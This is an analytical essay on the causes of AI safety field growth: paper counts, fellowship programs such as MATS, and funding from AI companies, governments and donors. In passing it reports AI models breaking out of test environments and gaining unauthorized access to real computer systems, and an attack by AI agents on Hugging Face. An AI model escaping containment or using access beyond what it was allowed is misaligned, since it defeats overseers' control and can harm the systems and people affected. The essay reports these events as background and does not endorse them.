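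The timing of this growth is much easier to explain by established researchers than by newcomers. Silva and Oduro counted 420 more papers in 2024 than in 2023. MATS had 60 scholars in summer 2023 and 63 the following winter. Even if each had published a separate safety paper at a 2024 conference, they would account for less than 30% of the increase. The true share must be far lower, since some scholars worked on the same projects and many had published nothing by the end. Other programs also trained people, but making up the difference would have taken several hundred more newcomers who published quickly.

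The timing also doesn't fit the training route. MATS applications rose sharply for the program that began in summer 2024, but by then the last of the three conferences' deadlines for that year had passed. Those applicants could have contributed to the further doubling in 2025, but not to the jump before it.

Most of the 2024 papers therefore probably came from people who could already do machine learning research in 2022. ChatGPT's success might have persuaded them that safety mattered, or just given them a popular system to study. Other explanations fit the same dates. GPT-4 and the open letters came within six months of ChatGPT, and in 2023 Meta released models that outside researchers could download and modify. New grants and safety jobs could also have contributed. These events came too close together for annual paper counts to separate their effects.

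### New models as something to study

A test for dangerous behavior is informative only if the model is capable of the behavior. For example, if researchers test whether a model will break out of a test environment to finish a task, a model too weak to find a security hole will stay inside whatever its inclinations, so a negative result is almost meaningless. The same experiment is worth running on a model that can find the hole, because the result could go either way. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, similarly made it more useful to study whether those steps accurately reflect how a model reached its answer. Researchers could ask this about earlier models, but it matters more when a model relies on the steps to solve hard problems.

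Researchers with access to the model can follow this route without a company's help. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found odd fragments of text that made a GPT model malfunction, and in one case the model insulted Watkins. MATS lists their work among its alumni's research. In MATS's summer 2023 program, which started its research phase four months after GPT-4 came out, a third of the final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations.

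Not every change of topic can be credited to a new model. In the next MATS program, interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, featured in 52% of presentations. In the summer, the main kind of interpretability research had accounted for about a fifth of projects. No single model release explains a swing that large in half a year. But 16 of the 23 mentors were new, and MATS admits scholars to work with particular mentors.

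The paper counts support the research route more strongly. Most of the growth in Silva and Oduro's count was in work such as attacking and testing models, which a capable public chatbot makes easier. This route also explains how the number of papers could grow so much faster than the headcount of dedicated safety organizations.

Limited access to models could restrict this route in future. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes models that escaped from testing in 2026. These were internal models, which outsiders can't examine. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) notes that Anthropic hired METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate its incidents. Such an investigation can begin within months, but few people can take part. Even a public release may not last. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and the US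 government restricted it days later, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. If companies or governments keep the most capable models away from outside researchers, each new model may lead to fewer papers than ChatGPT did.

### The surge of September 2026

By late summer 2026, the year had brought Claude Mythos, another powerful Anthropic model, and an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and PBS reported that both had paused some evaluations to add safeguards. In early September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives in a race to build superintelligence. Newton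 put the post's views at 159 million. A reply by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, drew another 41 million. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

View counts are a poor guide to how many people will join a field, because one person can account for several views and scrolling past a post takes no effort. Still, this reaction was larger than earlier ones. Another Anthropic safety researcher had resigned in February and caused only a minor stir, and Hubinger had been giving similar warnings since at least 2022. Since the message had hardly changed, events in between probably explain the larger reaction. Newton pointed to the Hugging Face attack and a general turn in public opinion against AI.

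OpenAI's chief scientist had published his own warning just days earlier, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast on the day of the resignation. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, also reported that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal*, and suspected that he had asked safety advocacy groups to spread the post. If so, the surge was partly self-reinforcing, because a larger field has more people to spread a message. Lambert thought nobody involved had expected the post to spread so far.

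Almost none of the data available by the end of 2026 can show the surge's effects. Researchers submitted their NeurIPS 2026 papers in May, before the Hugging Face attack. MATS had closed applications for its autumn program in June. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps for about 20 people at a time, set a July 1 deadline for its September and October camps, according to *This summer, four more ML4Good bootcamps are coming to Europe!*. Even the MATS round that drew a record 2,210 applications closed in January, before the year's main events. If newcomers take 13 to 35 months to publish, those who joined because of Coxon's post will present their first conference papers between October 2027 and August 2029.

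Applications will respond sooner, but they will be hard to interpret. One fellowship in Cambridge had a deadline on September 13, within a week of the post. Its organizers could compare applications from before and after the post, but people tend to apply in the last few days anyway. The number of places is also increasing. A recruiter's advertisement, Jack & Jill's *Course Operations Lead at BlueDot Impact*, described BlueDot as growing from 3,000 to more than 10,000 participants a year, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* announced another introductory course in October. AI tools have probably also made applications quicker to write, so the same amount of interest may now produce more applications.

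### Did earlier field-building decide what attention became?

People who build training programs can reasonably object that news brings nobody into a field unless someone is ready to receive newcomers. Jones's figures support this. About 51% of applicants to BlueDot's March 2024 course, and 60% of those it accepted, came on someone's recommendation. The effective altruism community accounted for 20%, 80,000 Hours for another 15%, and web searches for 8%. Applicants from existing networks were also more likely to be accepted. BlueDot accepted 63% of those who had heard of the course through the forum LessWrong, compared with 15% of those who came from the YouTube channel Rational Animations.

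Referral figures, however, record only the last step. Someone frightened by GPT-4 might have asked a friend what to do, and the friend might have suggested BlueDot. That person would count as a referral even though GPT-4's launch had prompted the search.

Limits on places are stronger evidence for the objection. A fellowship brings in roughly as many people as it has places or suitable applicants, whichever is fewer. MATS had about 120 places for its 2,210 applicants in summer 2026, or one for every 18. Doubling the applications would have added no fellows to that round, though it might have led to stronger ones being chosen. BlueDot faced a similar limit in early 2024, when the number of course places depended on how many discussion leaders it could find.

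Some of the growth after ChatGPT also came from people who were interested in AI safety before its release. BlueDot Impact followed up the students who took its alignment course in January 2022. Only 18 worked on AI safety when they started, but 123 did two years later. The gain of 105 equals 15% of the field's estimated growth between 2022 and 2025, although BlueDot's definition of a safety job may be looser than the one used for that estimate. The follow-up had no comparison group, and people who sign up for such a course are unusually likely to look for safety work anyway. Even so, employers could later hire from people trained before ChatGPT's release.

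But the number of places depended on more than the field's earlier work. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported that both money and mentors' time limited MATS's winter 2023–24 program. Mentors were later easier to find, and MATS accepted only 27% of those who applied to mentor in its winter 2026 program. It may have rejected many on quality, or it may have lacked the money for more scholars, in which case donors were limiting the number of places.

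The objection is also much weaker for papers than for fellowships. A machine learning professor who started testing chatbots in 2023 already had students, computers and a salary. The field's earlier work may have suggested some of the research questions, but the professor could publish without a place on one of its programs.

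## How much of the growth was paid for by AI companies, governments and donors?

AI companies, governments and donors have paid for most of the new jobs in AI safety. A news story can make someone want to work in the field, but a job exists only if somebody pays for it. Knowing who pays a salary isn't enough to establish why the money was available, or whether the person would have found safety work anyway.

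Since *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists staff by employer, it allows a rough split of the 700 or so people added since 2022:

| Payer | Staff in 2025 | Added since 2022 | Share of the people added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI companies | 110 | At most 95 | At most 14% |
| UK, EU and US government bodies | 135 | 135 | 19% |
| Everyone else | 848 | At least 470 | At least 67% |

The company figure is a maximum because it subtracts only Anthropic's 15 people from 2022, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety teams then. "Everyone else" is mostly nonprofits funded by grants, but it also includes universities and startups with private investors, such as the interpretability company Goodfire, which has 29 people. On these numbers, donors probably paid for more of the growth than companies or governments did. However, the company figures may be far too low, which could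 change that ranking.

### Safety teams inside AI companies

McAleese's list gives 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic in 2025, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five on a new team at Meta. It also lists ten governance staff each at DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic's rise from 15 to 40 is growth of about 39% a year, somewhat faster than the 30% for technical work as a whole, though both Anthropic figures are guesses.

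Outsiders have trouble counting these teams. McAleese found organizations with the help of Google's Gemini and estimated their staff from their websites, but AI companies don't publish lists of who works on safety, and job titles don't always show it. McAleese acknowledged missing people who call themselves language model researchers and divide their time between running benchmarks and developing alignment methods. Such people are probably common at companies, where making a model refuse dangerous requests is also part of making a product. The list has no governance staff for Anthropic. In the discussion under lukeprog's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a professional grantmaker said that McAleese had undercounted company staff and that projections based on the list weren't trustworthy.

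Many more than 110 people inside the companies are interested in the subject. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI might be advancing faster than people's ability to control it, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Business Insider* article. The signatures can't be used to correct the count, because signing a letter doesn't mean someone works in safety. But an undercount could easily matter. If the companies had 200 more safety staff than the list shows, all hired since 2022, their share of the growth would be as much as 33%.

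Companies also pay for safety work elsewhere. Leading developers and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million, and it has made grants to university researchers. Some support comes as computing power, which METR accepts from frontier AI companies, although it takes no money from them or their employees. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a blog post very critical of METR, says that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in credits donated by OpenAI.

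Hiring by AI companies is only partly an outside cause of AI safety's growth. A firm with a popular chatbot would have commercial reasons to stop it from misbehaving even if the AI safety field did not exist. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they worried about AI's effects on humanity, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the biggest donor to AI safety nonprofits, helped them start the company. Some of Anthropic's safety jobs therefore exist because people already concerned about AI risk founded it.

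### Government institutes and the 19% figure

The British government moved first, announcing £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on advanced AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Congress provided up to $10 million to establish it. The European Commission opened its AI Office in 2024. Both national institutes changed their names and purposes in 2025, and the US institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

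McAleese's list has 75 people at the UK institute (50 technical and 25 in governance), 50 at the EU AI Office and ten at the US center. That makes 135. None of these bodies existed in 2022, so all their posts count as growth:

135 / 700 ≈ 19%

Governments paid for more of the growth in governance work (85 of about 400 people, or 21%) than in technical work (50 of about 330, or 15%).

The 19% is a rough estimate. Leaving out the 143 technical staff at organizations that the 2022 list had missed raises the governments' share to 24%. If the list has missed 200 recent hires at companies, the share falls to 15%. The staff numbers for the institutes are also estimates, and if their true total were 270, they would account for about a third of the growth. The calculation also leaves out smaller state-backed bodies, including two in China with a total of 15 people.

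A deeper problem is that the sum only counts people on payrolls, which reveals little about what caused the growth. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* notes that many people at the institutes came from nonprofits and had gained their experience in donor-funded fellowships or research programs. Suppose that 60 of the 135 already worked in AI safety. If their old employers never replaced them, the institutes would have added only 75 people to the field, or 11% of the growth. If the old employers replaced all 60 with newcomers to the field, the institutes would have added all 135, even though the headcounts would be the same.

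Government posts can also be easier to create than to fill. Alexander Berger, who runs the foundation Coefficient Giving, told Smith (2026) that the institutes had struggled to keep staff (*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

Since 2025, governments have been moving from voluntary testing towards rules. The EU AI Office was due to become the first regulator with binding powers over frontier AI on August 2, 2026, according to Founders Pledge (2026), a charity that advises donors. In June, President Trump ordered the US government to test frontier models' cyberattack abilities before release, with developers giving agencies up to 30 days of early access. Founders Pledge argued that sufficiently capable models force governments to respond whatever their politics. If so, better models are the outside cause, and the institutes are one way they affect the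 field.

Rules can also create jobs outside government. A proposal in Massachusetts would give independent auditors advance access to models and the power to question AI companies. Irwin (2026) reported in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the right skills to staff such a system, and that training them may take longer than many realize.

### Donors' budgets grew faster than headcount

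The largest donor organization in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Total giving to AI safety from all donors was still below $5 billion by mid-2026, on 80,000 Hours' best guess, but annual amounts have risen steeply:

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
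| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | About $9 million | AI safety, all donors |
| 2024 | $46 million | Technical AI safety, Coefficient only |
| 2025 | $157 million | Technical AI safety, Coefficient only |
| 2025 | Over $400 million | AI safety, Coefficient only |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion (planned) | AI safety, Coefficient only |

Between 2017 and 2025, giving grew by at least 61% a year, since the later figure leaves out every donor except one.

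The surge came too late to explain much of the growth described so far. Coefficient more than tripled its technical grants in 2025. The number of safety papers at leading conferences had already more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, and McAleese finished his headcount in September 2025, before most of the new grants could have led to hiring. Earlier giving matters more for that period, and one small grant helped the field to recruit for itself. Berger described it in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In 2019, Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS, whose first round had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By 2026, MATS was reporting that over 80% of its alumni worked full-time in AI safety.

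More recent grants are much larger. Redwood Research, which McAleese lists with ten people, received $36 million in November 2025. In July 2026, Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organization previously called Sequent. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the researchers need. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the two organizations first spoke. The grant is slightly larger than Coefficient's total funding for technical safety in 2025, although it may cover several years and some of it will buy computing.

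Donors now have trouble spending their AI safety money. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide choose AI safety grants. Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog), a managing director at Coefficient, wrote that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, he said, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

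The writer Scott Alexander doubted this, naming five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million. He also noted that another funder, SFF, hires temporary grantmakers who distribute millions after a month or two of investigation. Muehlhauser replied that an organization might be waiting for review, might want money from other donors, or might have worthwhile uses for more money that still fell short of Coefficient's standard. He added that his team spends much of its time finding founders for projects that don't exist yet, which takes far longer than judging applications. Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, calculated that there were only about 28 safety workers per grantmaker and suggested that some grantmakers should do research instead. Whoever is right, a donor's budget doesn't reliably indicate how much hiring happens in the same year.

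### Why donors' money is tied to AI progress

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, an Associated Press story, put Anthropic's valuation at $1.5 trillion. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, which would be worth $75 billion at that price, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Those pledges are not legally binding.

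Before the listing, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI going public would create about $370 billion in charitable assets. If the owners spend a tenth of that each year, they would spend $37 billion annually, which Berger rounded to about $40 billion. Forbes estimated roughly $300 billion over several years, according to Fortune (2026). Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so an extra $40 billion a year would increase giving by about 6%.

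Most of this money will probably go to other causes, but even one percent of $40 billion is $400 million, about what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much would come through Coefficient, because the individual donors will decide for themselves.

Donor funding is a poor candidate for an independent cause of the field's growth, because it depends partly on progress in AI. Better models raise the value of AI companies, which makes the donors who own shares in them richer. Better models also make AI more dangerous, which gives those donors more reason to spend on safety, and they make some safety research easier. Berger gave this last effect as the reason technical grants increased in 2025. His staff saw that more capable models had made experimental safety work more tractable, and concluded that money and people were now the main limits. If grants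 and headcount rise together, part of the correlation comes from better models increasing both.

Coefficient Giving's spending on global health helps separate the effect of donors' wealth from the effect of danger from AI. In 2026, Coefficient raised its allocation to charities recommended by GiveWell, many of which prevent malaria and other diseases, from $175 million to $1 billion. It said this was mostly because it had come to expect more future giving from Good Ventures and other donors. More capable AI doesn't make malaria worse, so the increase can't reflect greater danger from AI. Planned AI safety spending rose about 2.5-fold in the same year, while the GiveWell allocation rose almost sixfold. Donors' greater wealth alone might therefore account for the 2026 increase in AI safety funding. The comparison is imperfect, because cuts in government aid had left global health charities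 in greater need and Coefficient called the increase a one-off.

A fall in AI companies' value would have the opposite effect. Austin Chen wrote *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) for a strategy meeting in October 2026 and later published it with comments from about five people. Its first question was how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter passed on an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's Claude and said they would have guessed higher. Although this is weak as a forecast, a 10% chance is high enough to matter to anyone planning a career.

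Chen then asked how exposed the field's funders were. Company employees and the OpenAI Foundation were obviously exposed, and he suspected that Moskovitz and another large donor, Jaan Tallinn, also had much of their wealth invested in AI. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes the *New York Times* as reporting that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025. The stake would now be worth billions. The transfer means that they won't personally profit, but the charitable money remains exposed to a crash unless the nonprofit sells the shares and buys something else.

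Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, 70% of it in AI companies, and spends a tenth of its assets each year. If those companies lose 80% of their value and its other investments hold steady, its assets fall to $4.4 billion and its annual spending falls from $1 billion to $440 million. The other investments might fall too. Anthropic employees told one of Chen's commenters that an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy.

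Another comment suggested that this might be fine, since funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled. On that view, donors have a good reason to hold AI shares, because they will have the most money when the danger is greatest. The argument depends on companies losing value because the technology stops improving. If today's leading companies lost value for some other reason, safety budgets would shrink while models kept getting more capable. Chen gave the example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favor of a rival.

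*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) described independent scrutiny of AI as becoming a "derivative of frontier AI valuations." That description fits recent funding better than earlier funding, because Moskovitz made his first fortune at Facebook and Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT.

### When more money raises pay instead of headcount

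A larger budget can go toward hiring more people or raising the pay of existing staff. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee used survey data on wages to show that a significant part of increases in US government research spending went into higher pay for scientists, especially in fields close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists can't change quickly because training takes years. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research government spending buys might be 30% to 50% too high. Higher pay also made research more expensive for private firms that received no government money.

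The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of supply, ε, which is the percentage by which the number of available people rises when pay rises by 1%. If the whole budget goes on pay and everyone earns the same, headcount is proportional to the budget raised to the power ε/(1 + ε). The table shows the effect of doubling the budget.

| Elasticity of supply, ε | Rise in headcount | Rise in pay |
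| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 15% | 74% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 4 | 74% | 15% |

AI safety seems to be near the top of this table for experienced researchers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told *Business Insider* in the summer of 2026 that the nonprofit wanted to become several times larger and could already raise the money it needed, but couldn't find enough qualified people. It had 35 staff, compared with the 31 McAleese had listed a year earlier. METR's 2026 advertisement for a research post, *Member of Technical Staff*, offered $285,548 to $503,116 a year. In September, it advertised a computer forensics post at up to $578,583.

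METR competes with top AI companies for staff. It describes its base salaries as competitive with theirs, but it can't offer shares. Coefficient has the same difficulty. Berger wrote that some people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company, and that they consider that work about as valuable. He was considering raising pay, and expected to help other safety organizations do the same. Resolution already pays well above nonprofit and academic rates. Each decision makes sense for the employer, but if the same few hundred people move between employers, the field's wage bill rises without adding to its headcount.

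The shortage looks different to beginners. MATS turns away most of its applicants, and one commenter under Muehlhauser's post complained that organizations kept announcing a lack of talent and then rejecting nearly everyone who applied. Both accounts can be true. Muehlhauser said Coefficient had successfully hired people straight out of university, but could take only so many before it needed more experienced managers. More money can therefore readily bring in more beginners, but not more people who can supervise them. As today's beginners gain experience, the same budget should pay for more people, with less of it going to higher salaries.

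A crash in AI valuations would reverse part of this effect. Donors would have less to spend, but companies would probably pay less too, so nonprofits could hire people they can't afford now. Headcount would fall less than budgets.

### What it costs to change a researcher's topic

Funders who can't find enough safety researchers can try to persuade other scientists to switch. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists study. The NIH sometimes sets aside money for a particular topic and invites applications, so Myers compared scientists' earlier work with the topics they then applied to study. Even a small change required substantial funding. But the scientists who pursued these targeted grants also seemed more productive, which might more than make up for the extra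 cost.

Coefficient used a similar method in 2025, when it published a list of technical safety topics and asked for proposals. It made more than 200 technical grants that year. If machine learning researchers resemble Myers's biomedical scientists, some of that money compensated people for switching to safety, and the rest funded research by people who already worked on it.

Safety papers jumped in 2024, before the surge in grants, which suggests that many machine learning researchers could switch to safety easily. A biologist who changes subject, by contrast, may need new materials and years of background knowledge. But the people who can switch most easily tend to do so first, so moving researchers into subjects further from their own, such as the theoretical alignment work that Resolution wants to expand, will probably cost much more per person.

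## Does the field now bring in its own people?

Recruiting researchers from other subjects is expensive, so AI safety also trains newcomers. If those newcomers later train or hire others, the field can keep growing after an outside push ends.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, for example, took part in the program's first round, whose fellows came from the course that BlueDot Impact now runs, he said in Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from early 2026. MATS has since trained 446 fellows. One early cohort included the founders of two research organizations, Apollo Research and Timaeus, according to *Kay Kozaronek*, MATS's profile of another alumnus. Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, has since become a MATS mentor, and MATS quotes him as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS."

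Individual stories can't show how often this happens. The table lists four ways members could bring in others and the data that would show each one happening.

| Channel | How one person adds another | Data that would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentoring | A researcher supervises a newcomer, who stays | Careers of fellows compared with those of people who narrowly missed a place |
| Alumni who mentor or found organizations | A former newcomer supervises or hires others | Share of alumni who do so, how long it takes them, and how many of their recruits are new to the field |
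| Referrals | A member persuades someone to apply, or vouches for them | Whether the person would have applied anyway, and whether the job would have stayed empty |
| Courses taught by graduates | Someone who finished a course teaches the next one | Share of teachers who are graduates, and how many of their students get safety jobs |

### What alumni careers show

MATS reports that around 10% of its alumni, or roughly 45 people, have co-founded AI safety startups. Kidd said the 80% or so of alumni who work in the field include independent researchers living on grants. That group can be large soon after the program. MATS found that 61% of scholars in its spring 2024 extension were working full-time on AI safety within five months, but only 6% were at technical safety organizations. A third were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a doctorate and 17% had not found a job.

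Other fellowships seem to have similar results. Christopher Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and also found about 80% still in the field. He described this figure as rough because he had classified people's work quickly and without a formal definition of safety work. He estimated that 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

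These figures give a rough upper limit on how many people MATS adds to the field. MATS now takes about 300 fellows a year, according to its job advertisement *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026). If 80% stay in the field, that is 240 people a year, or 0.22 for each of the 1,100 people in the field in 2025. A self-reinforcing rate of 0.22 could explain the lower estimates of headcount growth without any outside cause. But the calculation assumes that no fellows already worked in the field or would have joined it without MATS. If half would have joined anyway, the rate falls to 0.11, before subtracting people who leave.

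Clay had no data on what fellows would have done without a fellowship, and called this the biggest open question. MATS could partly answer it with its waiting list. In summer 2026, it made 126 offers and waitlisted another 63 people whom at least one mentor had ranked. If the people at the top of the waiting list are nearly as likely to work in AI safety two years later as those who only just got in, the program mostly trains people who would have joined the field anyway. If they are much less likely to, it is adding people to the field.

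Founders are harder to assess because someone else pays for the jobs they create. If a donor would have funded the same number of jobs elsewhere, a new organization only moves them. But donors now have trouble finding enough projects to fund, so a capable founder probably adds jobs. Those jobs may not be in safety, however. In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, a critic warned that young people encouraged to start safety organizations would tend to end up selling training environments to AI companies. The essay's author knew of only two such startups from the safety community, compared with about 150 organizations promoting safety, but the critic expected many more because the business had only recently become profitable.

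### Do mentors limit the number of newcomers?

If the number of mentors were fixed, training programs could not produce self-reinforcing growth, however many people applied. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* makes it possible to see where applicants dropped out in summer 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
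| Reached mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's team | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

MATS could have accepted 50% more people from the applications it received, all of them wanted by at least one mentor. It also used automated scoring to narrow the pool before mentors saw it, partly because mentors could not review everyone.

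A shortage of willing mentors doesn't explain the limit, though it may have done so earlier. In summer 2023, Rocket, Gil and colleagues had 15 mentors for 60 scholars, or four scholars each. MATS said it had turned down only about two people who offered to mentor that summer. By summer 2026, the program had about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, or 1.2 fellows each. At the 2023 ratio, 100 mentors could have taken 400 fellows, although some of the newer mentors may work in teams or have less time.

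Good mentors may still be scarce. Kidd put the growth in mentor applications at about 50% a year, but MATS now rejects most of them. When MATS described its selection process, it used a quality threshold rather than a fixed number of places. Its rule of thumb was to accept anyone advisers rated 7 out of 10 or higher, plus some people rated between 5 and 7 to broaden the range of research. A September 2026 job advertisement shows that MATS was still headhunting mentors, and lists funding, office space, housing and research managers as its changing constraints. Donors can pay for all of these, so the size of each cohort depends partly on outside money even when its mentors come from within the field.

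People who finish the fellowship often seem to face the same shortage of supervisors that Muehlhauser described at Coefficient. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that this shortage was a major limit on hiring juniors. Kidd said that fast-growing organizations ask whether a new person is good enough to justify the extra management, and that one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 direct reports. Some larger organizations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

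Today's fellows could relieve this shortage, but only after some delay. Suppose 100 mentors train 300 fellows a year, 80% of the fellows stay in the field, and a tenth of those who stay eventually become mentors. Each mentor then produces k = 0.24 new mentors a year. If fellows need T years of experience before they can mentor, and no mentors leave, the number of mentors grows at a continuous rate r given by:

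r = k e^(−rT)

With no delay, r is 24% a year. With a four-year delay, it falls to about 14%. If only one in a hundred of those who stay becomes a mentor, r is about 2%. So the self-reinforcing effect could be strong or negligible depending on the share of alumni who return as mentors, which MATS's summary of alumni careers doesn't include.

Kidd said that applications from fellows and mentors were growing by roughly 50% a year, while the field was growing by about 25%. He suggested that high hiring standards and a shortage of founders might explain the gap. The 25% comes from McAleese's headcounts, which are also compatible with growth of 44%, so the gap may be much smaller. If the gap is real, the number of people trying to enter the field is growing faster than the field's ability to employ them.

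### Referrals and courses

Employers told MATS that a strong reference from someone they trust is worth more than credentials, interviews or even publications. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 21 of the 123 respondents credited the program with a reference from their mentor, and 24 credited it with professional connections. Slightly more mentioned research skills (32) or a stronger résumé (30). Respondents chose to take part and were probably more successful than average.

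A referral can decide who gets a job without making the field any larger. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people involved in hiring or supporting talent. One organization had received 670 applications for a single post. The field gains one person whether or not a friend's recommendation decides which applicant gets that post.

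Relying on referrals could even slow growth. Interviewees said outside forces were pushing people towards AI safety, including layoffs in government, nonprofits and technology companies, and public discussion of AI risk. But five people on the hiring side described questions that tested candidates' familiarity with the safety community, such as which events they had attended. Some posts stayed open for months despite hundreds of applications. A reference adds someone to the field if it persuades an employer to fill such a post, or if the referrer first interested the candidate in AI safety. Counts of hires made through referrals don't show how many fit either case.

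There is even less evidence on courses taught by graduates. Clay found that only 12.4% of fellows had done another fellowship first, which suggests that most come from outside the fellowship system. They may still have taken shorter courses, since people are less likely to list less competitive programs on LinkedIn, but this evidence doesn't identify who taught them.

### Most new papers have no visible link to the field

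The team that counted safety papers at the three leading machine learning conferences also looked for links between those papers and the dedicated safety field. It listed safety organizations, training programs and funders, then searched for their names on each paper's first page and in its acknowledgments. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention.

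The team found links for five of the nine safety papers from 2019 and for 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text it could retrieve. The number without a link therefore rose from four to 804:

(804 − 4) / (954 − 9) = 800 / 945 ≈ 85%

So about 85% of the added papers have no known link. The 2019 sample is tiny but barely affects this figure, which would still be 84% or 85% if all nine of its papers had been linked, or none of them. Errors in the 2026 data matter slightly more. The team estimated that it had missed about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for this raises the linked papers from 150 to about 167 and lowers the 85% to 83%. If all 45 papers that it could not retrieve were linked too, the figure would be 79%. The error could be larger if the list left out whole organizations, such as the Chinese groups missing from McAleese's headcount.

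A link is also weak evidence that the field caused a paper. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the safety papers from all years, but it would employ machine learning researchers whether or not an AI safety field existed. Coefficient Giving is acknowledged in 120 papers, by far the most of any philanthropic funder, but some of the researchers it funded might have done the same work with other money.

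One reading of the 85% is that outside demand drew in ordinary machine learning researchers. Chatbots became popular, companies needed them to behave as intended, and conferences accepted papers on the subject. The papers' topics partly support this reading. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 584 are about adversarial robustness and red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) and another 457 are about training models to behave as intended, all of which is useful to companies selling chatbots. Only nine papers are about AI control, which aims to make AI systems safe to use even if they are trying to cause harm. Control is closely associated with Redwood Research, a dedicated safety organization. However, much of the field's own work appears outside the main conferences, so these counts understate its interest in control.

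The other reading is that ideas spread from the core field to people it never paid. A professor might read a safety organization's paper and assign a student a good problem from it. A search for employers and funders would find no link between the student's paper and the core field. Interpretability, the largest topic with 657 papers, fits either reading, because both safety organizations and universities have worked on it for years.

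Papers without a link can also come from self-reinforcing growth within universities. Suppose a professor starts studying safety because of ChatGPT and then trains five doctoral students in it. The students joined through the professor rather than because of an outside event, but all six people would count as unlinked. The 85% therefore doesn't measure the share of growth that outside drivers caused.

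### Were academics contributing all along?

Some of these researchers may not be new at all. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a forum post from 2020, argued that standard estimates of the field's size left out academics whose work was relevant to safety even though they had other aims. It put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000 and estimated the relevant share, SR, with a formula that simplifies to:

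SR = SL × (C × CS + S)

C is the share of AI work that aims to improve capabilities, and S is the share that aims to make present systems safe. CS is the share of capabilities work that also helps with present safety, and SL is the share of present safety work that also helps with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI.

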